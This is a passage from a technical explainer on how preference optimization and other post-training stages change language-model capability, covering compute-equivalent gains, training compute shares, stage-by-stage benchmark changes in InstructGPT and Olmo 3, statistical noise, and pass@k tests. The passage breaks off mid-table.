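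Preference optimization doesn't increase the compute needed to generate each word of an answer, whereas verification multiplies the compute needed for an answer by 200. The table makes InstructGPT look slightly better than it should, because preference optimization often makes answers longer. In one of the experiments on length described earlier, the average answer more than doubled in length, which would also more than double the compute needed to generate it.

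Few-shot prompting gets a CEG of more than 26 without changing the model. Verification gets the same figure by choosing among solutions that the 6B model could already write. A high CEG can therefore reflect only a gain in usability. It measures how much pre-training a technique can replace on a given test, but it doesn't show that the model can produce anything new.

### Estimates for newer models

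Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has since applied the method to reasoning models, which get extra training, including reinforcement learning, to work through problems at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of one developer's models against their pre-training compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divides that by the compute of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model was probably built.

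On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

This gain comes from thinking for longer as well as from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could compare both versions with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training and extra thinking contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so a total gain of 10x would mean about 3.2x from each. That calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes a larger share of recent progress to the extra compute models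 use when they answer. If he is right, training's share is even smaller.

The estimate covers only reasoning training. Ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o have also had RLHF-style post-training, so the baseline already includes whatever preference optimization contributed. Reasoning models improved most on mathematics and barely at all on a creative writing benchmark, whereas InstructGPT's largest CEG was on preferences, measured over prompts that mostly asked for writing and ideas. In both cases, the CEG is highest on tasks similar to those that training rewarded.

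A broader scale would make the result depend less on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model $m$ has a single capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

A model scores 50% when its capability, $C_m$, equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues model capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, $F_m$, so that $C_m = k\ln F_m + a_m$, where $a_m$ stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. A technique that raises capability by $\Delta$ at fixed compute therefore has a CEG of $e^{\Delta/k}$.

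They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which average 0.168. In their table, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1 at its high setting has 2.28. The difference of 0.51 gives a CEG of about 21 with the average $k$, 13 with the highest and 70 with the lowest. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking is 0.25, which gives a CEG of about 4.4, with a range from 3.5 to 8. All of these fall within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100, but that range is so wide that the agreement is only weak support for the estimates.

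Ho and colleagues find that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about 6 each year, with estimates from 1 to 50. This rate includes every kind of improvement in how developers train models, so it can't be used to estimate the gain from post-training, let alone preference optimization.

No published study seems to have measured the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from preference optimization alone on a model from 2025 or 2026, though some of what such an estimate would need already exists.

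*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that researchers have extended scaling studies of reinforcement learning to preference optimization, and that performance can improve steadily as compute grows. Calculating a CEG from a curve of performance against reinforcement learning compute also requires a curve of performance against pre-training compute for models without preference optimization.

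*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes closer in method. It fits one formula that predicts a model's reward from its size, its pre-training tokens and its reinforcement learning compute. An analyst could use such a formula to estimate how much extra pre-training would replace a given amount of reinforcement learning at different scales. However, the paper studies training for reasoning rather than preference optimization, and its simulated budgets stop at $10^{21}$ FLOP, about 300 times less than GPT-3 needed.

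To measure the missing figure, a developer would pre-train models of at least three sizes efficiently and give them all the same SFT. The scores of these SFT models would supply the scaling curve. The developer would then apply preference optimization to each model, run the control of extra SFT on the preferred answers, and use the curve to convert each gain into equivalent training compute. Comparing the sizes would show whether the CEG changes with scale. The tests should include some that have known answers and on which larger SFT models clearly do better, since the CEG means little on other tests.

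Ho and colleagues' scale could serve as the common measure, but only for models with scores on at least four of its benchmarks, and developers rarely publish that many for an SFT checkpoint. Its benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model could become much more pleasant to use without its score on the scale changing.

### What preference training costs

The CEG leaves out the compute used by the technique itself, which is negligible for InstructGPT. Davidson and colleagues estimated this compute by counting tokens. SFT took 16 passes over about 13,000 examples, which at 2,048 tokens each is 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of the 300 billion that GPT-3 trained on. Reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers, which comes to 0.17% by the same method. Training the reward model took almost no compute in comparison.

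Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a computer that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day). Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60. SFT therefore used 0.13% as much compute as pre-training, in line with the other estimate, but RLHF used 1.6%, almost ten times the other estimate.

The pre-training text that OpenAI mixed into RLHF probably explains the gap. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pre-training examples for every answer in reinforcement learning. If those examples were also 2,048 tokens long, counting them raises the estimate from 0.17% to 1.6%, which matches the reported figure. Most of the compute for RLHF would then have gone into protecting benchmark scores, since the added text made little difference to raters' preferences.

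DPO can take even less compute. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 5 trillion tokens, then runs DPO on 200,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers, or 400 million tokens in total. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the frozen copy of the starting model adds about 2. The DPO stage then uses about 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. These figures exclude the time of the people who write and compare answers, which can be the larger expense.

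Other stages of post-training have become much less cheap. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates the compute that several developers used for reinforcement learning on reasoning:

| Model | Stage | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B | SFT | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT 175B | RLHF with pre-training text | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Under 0.01% |
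| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | About 20% |

The low figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are partly misleading because both models first went through SFT on reasoning written by other models, and the table doesn't count the compute used to train those models. At the high end, OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* predicts that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, so the share is likely to keep growing.

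This growth changes how much a given CEG reduces the total cost of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses the second definition of the CEG and estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute by about 10 times. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million and $2 million, which cuts the total cost by a factor of 9. If post-training cost $20 million in both cases, the total would fall by only a factor of 5.

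Any claim that post-training takes little compute therefore has to specify the stage. SFT and RLHF both took little compute for InstructGPT, and a DPO stage still can today. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1 took substantial compute, and the small amount used for preference optimization is no guide to how much was needed for the reasoning gains that now come in the same finished model.

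## Measuring benchmark differences at each training stage

A compute-equivalent gain begins with the difference between two benchmark scores. To find how much of that difference comes from preference optimization, an analyst can score every checkpoint on the same tests and subtract each score from the next:

$$M_{\text{final}}-M_{\text{base}}=(M_{\text{SFT}}-M_{\text{base}})+(M_{\text{PO}}-M_{\text{SFT}})+(M_{\text{final}}-M_{\text{PO}})$$

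Here $M_{\text{PO}}$ is the score after preference optimization and $M_{\text{final}}$ is the score after RLVR. Only the middle bracket measures preference optimization.

All the scores have to come from one harness, the program that prompts a model, samples its answers and grades them. The typical harness described in *Olmo 3* puts no worked examples in the prompt, samples at temperature 0.6, allows up to 32,768 tokens, and removes the model's reasoning before grading the answer. Base models do badly on prompts without examples, and *Olmo 3* evaluates them on a separate suite. Its stage-by-stage tables therefore start with the SFT model, which is enough for measuring preference optimization.

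### The alignment tax in early models

Ouyang and colleagues published scores for every stage of InstructGPT, including a version of RLHF without the pre-training text they later mixed in. The table gives the 175B models' scores when the prompt included worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and their scores, like the translation score, measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer.

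| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

All four scores were lower after plain RLHF than for GPT-3, but the drops didn't always happen at the same stage. SFT lowered the SQuADv2 score by 4 points, and RLHF lowered it by another 14. On HellaSwag, the whole drop happened during SFT, and RLHF recovered about 2 points of it.

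The prompt also affects which training stage seems responsible for a lower score. With worked examples, the decline on DROP came entirely from RLHF. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the RLHF model 13.1, so most of the decline came from SFT. These splits are approximate, since RLHF didn't start from this SFT model.

Mixing in pre-training text removed much of the damage. With worked examples in the prompt, the 175B InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, though it stayed behind on DROP and translation. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of strengthening the penalty for moving away from GPT-3, using the 1.3B model. Even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply reduced the reward.

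Some of the loss may come from the format of the answers. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." The answer is correct, but only 3 of its 12 words match the reference, so a simple word-overlap F1 score gives it 40%. Worked examples show the model that a short answer is enough, but the RLHF model lost 14 points on SQuADv2 even with them. An analyst would have to read the low-scoring answers to find out how much of the loss comes from wrong answers.

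The "tax" also refers only to the tests where scores fell. On RTE, a test of judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage, the 175B InstructGPT scored 77% when given worked examples, up from 61% for GPT-3 of the same size.

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. It lowered their small models' scores on many language tests. Their 13B and 52B models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some. This suggests that RLHF made the larger models' existing abilities easier to use, since the improvement disappeared when the prompt included examples.

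OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, which OpenAI took to suggest that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's capability. The result is good evidence that post-training added little to GPT-4's exam knowledge. It is weaker evidence about RLHF alone, because the comparison also covers SFT, and a gain at one stage could cancel a loss at the other. Multiple-choice questions also can't measure whether a model has become better at writing a long proof or a working program.

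### What DPO changed in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 gives a much clearer view because its developers released the checkpoints from every stage. Its Think models reason at length before they answer, while its Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows the 7B models' scores, each averaged over three runs.

| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL |
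|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
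| IFEval (instruction following) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The next table shows how many points the 32B models gained or lost at each stage. It uses the final 3.1 versions of both.

| Test | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: DPO | Think: RL |
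|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| PopQA | +4.8 | −3.5 | +3.9 | −6.1 |
| GPQA | +6.6 | +0.7 | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| MATH | +12.2 | +6.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2025 | +15.1 | +34.6 | +4.5 | +7.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | +14.2 | +5.1 | +6.1 | +1.4 |
| IFEval | −0.4 | +1.5 | −3.3 | +13.2 |
| IFBench | +6.6 | +3.4 | −2.6 | +33.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +27.5 | −9.9 | +9.5 | −9.5 |

DPO raised the chat scores of all four models by 7 to 28 points. It also raised their scores on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition math problems, by 5 to 15 points. These math gains are much larger than one would expect from a stage that mainly taught style.

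DPO barely raised scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit constraints such as a word limit. It raised MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points in the Instruct models and left them unchanged in the Think models. All four models gained about 4 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall. DPO probably didn't teach them many new facts, so they may have become more willing to answer or given fuller answers.

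The RL stage often reversed DPO's effects. During RL, PopQA scores fell in all four models and AlpacaEval scores fell in three. The 32B Think model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval after SFT, 78.6 after DPO and 69.1 again after RL. Someone comparing only the SFT and final checkpoints would conclude that preference optimization had no effect on chat.

This last stage also combines RLVR with rewards from another language model. About a fifth of the prompts for the Think models are general chat, and that model scores many of the answers. Some of the change at the RL stage therefore comes from training on a model's judgments, much as in RLHF.

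The large gains in the Instruct line also need careful interpretation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* explains that the 7B Instruct SFT stage started from the Think SFT model and trained it on answers without the long reasoning. This lowered the MATH score from 94.4 to 65.1. DPO then added 14.5 points, which still left the model almost 15 points below the Think SFT model. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 57.6 to 7.2 after Instruct SFT, then rose to 20.4 after DPO and 32.5 after the next stage. DPO may have taught the Instruct model to reason better in short answers, or it may have restored some of the working that Instruct SFT had trained away. In the Think line, which never had this loss, DPO lowered the 7B model's MATH score by 2 points.

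Results from a different model would help show whether these gains depend on the preference data or on Olmo 3 itself. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a different architecture, trained with DPO on the same Instruct data, and compares it with Olmo 3 7B at each stage. However, the model's developers changed some of the earlier SFT data, so a difference in the DPO gain would not come from architecture alone.

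### Gains from the difference between two answers

To make the preference pairs for training the Think models, the developers took two answers to each of 200,000 prompts, one from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. They labelled the larger model's answer as the better one without anyone judging the pair. They call this idea delta learning, after *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is.

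Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model on preference pairs in which a 3B model wrote the preferred answers and a 1.5B model wrote the rejected ones. The 8B model improved, and on 11 benchmarks it did about as well as Tülu 3, whose preference data relied on much stronger models.

The control experiment mentioned earlier from *Olmo 3* shows a similar effect with a strong teacher. The table gives the averages over ten benchmarks for an early version of the 7B Think model.

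| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the preferred answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The developers suspect that imitation cost the model almost 6 points because it had already trained on better data than this.

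DPO tended to help most where the two Qwen models differed most. They were 56 points apart on AIME 2025, where DPO raised the Olmo model's score by 7.5 points, but only 25 points apart on IFEval, where DPO lowered it by 4.5. Across the ten tests, the correlation between the gap and the gain is about 0.6, though it depends heavily on IFEval. If the pattern is real, it helps explain why DPO improved mathematics and code but not the ability to follow constraints, because the preference pairs would have contained less information about following constraints.

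The weak-teacher result rules out copying as the explanation for the gain, because the 8B model ended up better than both of its teachers. The model may already have been able to produce better answers, with the pairs indicating which direction to move in, which would make the gain elicitation. Or it may have learned something general about what separates good answers from bad ones and applied it beyond the examples. The Olmo developers argue that DPO does more than elicit existing ability, because it also raised the share of AIME problems that their model solved within up to 32 attempts.

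The Olmo 3 Think models got better at mathematics and programming through preference optimization, but the preferences came from a rule that labelled the bigger model's answer as the better one. The gains are evidence about the effect of training on contrasts between answers, and only weak evidence in the dispute about whether human feedback increases capabilities.

### Losses from longer preference training

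The Olmo developers made only one pass over their preference pairs and found that stopping early was important. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained four models for five passes over about 73,000 preference pairs. After each pass, they measured average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model, as judged by two AI models.

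The table compares two DPO checkpoints for each model, one with the best accuracy and one with the best win rate.

| Model | Best accuracy | Its win rate | Best win rate | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 33.1% | 6.2% | 16.3% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.6% | 57.1% | 71.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 46.6% | 51.5% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 57.4% |

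Choosing the 8B checkpoint with the highest win rate raises the win rate by half a point but lowers accuracy by almost 2 points. For the 1B model, the same choice lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The two smallest models can't lose much accuracy, because guessing would score about 29% on this mix of tests. The checkpoints may come from runs with different values of $\beta$, so the table may show a trade-off between settings as well as the effect of training time.

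More training didn't reliably improve win rates either. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the 360M model's win rate fell from 71.8% after one pass to 53.2% after five, and the 1B model's fell from about 45% to 12%. Najafi and Fyshe usually chose settings by checking how often a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, and this value of $\beta$ had done best on that check for every model. An analyst who sees a drop after DPO should therefore test whether a shorter run or a higher $\beta$ would have avoided it.

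The main term of their own method, MMPO, raises the probability of both answers in a pair, but raises the preferred one's more. They report that MMPO preserves general ability better than DPO and depends less on $\beta$. The claim about $\beta$ has good support up to 1B parameters. The claim about general ability is less convincing, because DPO's best accuracy was higher than MMPO's on both Llama models, by 1.0 and 2.8 points. The 8B runs also updated only a small set of added parameters, so they may understate what full training would do.

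InstructGPT showed a similar decline as training continued. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of RLHF for the 1.3B model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even though the training data included pre-training text.

### When the stages overlap

Subtracting the score before DPO from the score after it credits DPO with every gain made during that stage, including gains that RLVR would have produced later anyway. The Olmo developers tested this by training the 7B Think model with and without each stage. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks, from one run each.

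| | No RLVR | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

On average, DPO adds 2.6 points when it is the last stage and 2.2 when RLVR follows, so the gains from the two stages overlap very little. The overlap is much larger on some tests. DPO adds 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench without RLVR but only 2.7 with it, and 5.1 points on AIME 2025 without RLVR but only 1.8 with it.

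Both figures are correct, but the larger one measures DPO's effect on the SFT model, while the smaller one measures how much worse the finished model would be without DPO. The experiment doesn't measure what DPO would add after RLVR, which is the order used to train Apertus 1.5.

### Training data that resembles the test

A training stage can raise a benchmark score by training the model on material from that benchmark. The RL prompts for Olmo 3 include 15,000 to 20,000 problems from the training half of OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, and constraints sampled from IFEval. Both benchmarks are also used in the evaluation. The developers therefore use IFBench, whose test constraints the model has not seen, as a check. RL raised the 7B Think model's score by 12.3 points on IFEval and 13.3 on IFBench, so this gain seems to extend beyond the constraints used in training.

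Contamination is a more serious problem because the training data contains the test questions themselves. Its effect depends on which stage's data contains them. If they are in the preference data, only the later checkpoint benefits, and the gain from preference optimization looks too large. If they are in the pre-training data, both checkpoints have seen them, so some of the advantage cancels when the two are compared. But later training may make the model better at recalling the answers, which would look like an improvement in reasoning.

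The Olmo developers removed a post-training example if it contained at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences. They ignored common phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which had caused false matches. This kind of filter catches copies but can miss reworded or translated questions.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by using the test to choose between checkpoints. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that RLVR improved the 8B model on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval. The developers tested the model every 100 training steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval, so luck probably contributed to the gains on those two. The Olmo 3 developers likewise used their evaluation suite to choose the learning rate and the amount of data for DPO.

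If ten checkpoints are equally good and each IFEval score has a random error of about 0.9 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.4 points better than it is. Using tests that played no part in development avoids this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the previous generation of models, reports results on such tests.

### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose a model scores 70% on a 500-question test before preference optimization and 72% after it. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

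$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{500}+\frac{0.72\times0.28}{500}}=0.0287$$

The 95% interval is $2 \pm 1.96\times2.87$ points, or −3.6 to +7.6, so the result is compatible with a substantial loss. Distinguishing a 2-point gain from zero with this method would take about 4,000 questions.

Both models answered the same questions, though, so the analyst can do better by counting the questions on which they differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the later model got right and $c$ the number that only the earlier one got right. The standard error is then:

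$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If a later checkpoint gains 2 points on 500 questions, then $b-c=10$, where $b$ is the number of questions that only the later checkpoint answers correctly and $c$ is the number that only the earlier one does. If $b$ is 40 and $c$ is 30, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points. If $b$ is 15 and $c$ is 5, it runs from +0.3 to +3.7, which excludes zero. Readers can't tell whether a 2-point gain is noise or a real change unless the developer publishes the answers to individual questions.

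These intervals treat each answer as fixed, but a model that samples its answers will score differently on each run. *Olmo 3* measures how much scores varied across three runs of each of 14 models. The last column below uses those figures to estimate how large the gap between two checkpoints' three-run averages must be before sampling alone is unlikely to explain it.

| Test | Standard deviation between runs | Difference needed |
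|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 2.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.4 |

By this standard, DPO lowered the 7B Think model's MATH score by 2 points, probably lowered its IFEval score by 2 points, and had no detectable effect on MMLU. The 2.8-point gain on GPQA only just meets the standard.

Single runs are less reliable. The *Olmo 3* paper gives the 32B Think model's IFEval score after DPO as 80.6 in one table and 82.3 in another, with almost the same SFT score in both. DPO therefore lowers the score by 3.3 points in the first table and 1.4 in the second.

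Repeated runs of a test don't remove every kind of error. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the Olmo developers average the results of 32 attempts at each. That makes the score stable, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. Training is also random, so a second DPO run on the same data would produce a slightly different model. Measuring that variation means repeating the whole stage several times.

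### What an average hides

Developers often summarize a stage by its average effect across a suite of benchmarks, and the result depends on which benchmarks they include. For the 7B Think model, two groups of benchmarks that each look like a reasonable general suite show opposite effects from DPO. Between the same two checkpoints, the average score fell by 1.2 points on MMLU, BigBench-Hard (a set of reasoning puzzles), MATH, IFEval and IFBench, and rose by 5.5 points on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HumanEval+ (a coding test), LiveCodeBench and AlpacaEval.

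Averages also count a point on every test equally. The 7B Think model scored 94.4% on MATH after SFT, so later stages could add at most 5.6 points there, while AIME 2025 had room for 42. Including two years of AIME gives competition mathematics twice the weight of general knowledge. A developer who wants to show the effect of preference optimization should publish the change on each test with its interval, and choose the weights for any average before seeing the results.

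## Testing whether the base model could already do it

To find out whether preference optimization added an ability or made an existing one more reliable, an analyst can take the tasks the later model succeeds at, sample many answers to each from the earlier model, and check whether any are correct. The earlier model is the SFT checkpoint, or the base model if the claim is about all of post-training.

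### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, the analyst has to estimate this from $n$ sampled answers, of which $c$ are correct. Using $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives a figure that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator works out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers contain no correct one, and subtracts that share from 1:

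$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 2 of 10 sampled answers to a problem are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them miss both correct answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78%. Using $c/n$ as the chance that each answer is correct would have given $1-(1-2/10)^5$, or 67%. The analyst then averages the estimates over all the problems in the test. It helps to sample many more than $k$ answers, because when $n$ equals $k$ the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1.

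Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves each 5% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first problem 80% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 55%.

### How training reweights answers

As explained earlier, the ideal result of RLHF is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted according to its reward. Li and Liu derive this for a single prompt with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities $\pi(y)$ adding up to 1. Setting the derivative of the RLHF objective with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives:

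$$r(y)-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right]-\lambda=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every answer, so all it does is make the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

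Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and the reward for that answer is $5\beta$ higher than for any other answer. The log-odds of the good answer start at $\ln(1/99)$, or −4.6. Adding 5 brings them to 0.4, which raises the success rate to 60%. But the starting model would already find the good answer at least once in 63% of batches of 100 samples, since $1-0.99^{100}=0.63$.

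The table repeats the calculation for rarer answers and a larger reward.

| Starting probability | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Probability after training, reward $5\beta$ higher | Probability after training, reward $10\beta$ higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.5% | 69% |

In the bottom row, reweighting turns an answer that 100 samples would almost always miss into the model's usual one. Failing to find an answer in 100 samples of the starting model is therefore weak evidence that training created it.

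Real training may fall well short of this optimum, partly because RLHF learns only from answers that the model produces during training. If the model samples eight answers to a prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of these groups, and one with a probability of 0.01% appears in fewer than one in 1,000. DPO doesn't have this restriction. Its pairs can come from other models, as they did for Olmo 3, so they can include answers that the model being trained would almost never write.

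The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one problem can improve its answers to another.

### Best-of-n as a comparison for RLHF

Pass@k requires a way to check whether an answer is correct. For tasks without one, an analyst can use best-of-n, which samples $n$ answers from the SFT model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. If RLHF used the same reward model, both methods use the same information about what raters like, but only RLHF changes the language model. If best-of-n does as well as RLHF, the SFT model could already produce answers of that quality.

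In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared best-of-16 sampling, RLHF and SFT using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarizing Reddit posts, and RLHF beat SFT. The order was the same for news articles, which were not in the training data. On general instructions, however, RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three sets of prompts, and the team did not investigate why.

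The summarization result suggests that choosing among 16 samples could provide everything RLHF added there. The instruction result is harder to interpret, because best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$. With 16 samples, an answer that starts at 1% is chosen at most 15% of the time. Matching the 60% in the example above would take about 91 samples and a reward model that always recognized the good answer. An analyst should therefore try several values of $n$ before concluding that RLHF did more than selection.

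As another control, Li and Liu suggest running SFT on answers that a reward model or an automatic checker has selected. If this works as well as RLHF, the benefit came from selecting good answers, and reinforcement learning was only one way to get it.

### Accessible support

Li and Liu use the term accessible support for the behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They distinguish four regimes:

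| Regime | What the starting model does | What improvement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already produces the behaviour in ordinary use | Examples or preferences that make it consistent, as with format and style |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | A reward that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Would have to get through a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
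| Unsupported | Never produces it | New data, further pre-training or a different model |

The first two regimes are elicitation. The rise from 1% to 60% in the earlier example is tail reweighting, which Li and Liu think people are especially likely to mistake for a new capability. They think reinforcement learning can also help create a capability when developers combine it with something that changes which answers the model can reach, such as search or tools.

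Li and Liu don't establish which regime any real model is in. They report no experiments, and they acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator, so the result still depends on the budget the analyst chooses.

The boundary between a tail and a barrier is also unclear. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, the whole solution has a probability of about 1 in 170,000, which could be a barrier or a very long tail. As in the earlier example of a 200-step task, making each step more reliable can make the whole solution achievable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning overcomes what it calls the "Multiplicative Barrier" this way, so ordinary elicitation of each step may produce what Li and Liu would call discovery on the whole task.

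### Where base models overtake trained ones

The best-known pass@k experiment tested RLVR rather than preference optimization. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

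The trained models did better with one attempt. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples, so a better prompt might have helped them further.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table shows the results at different points in training.

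| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
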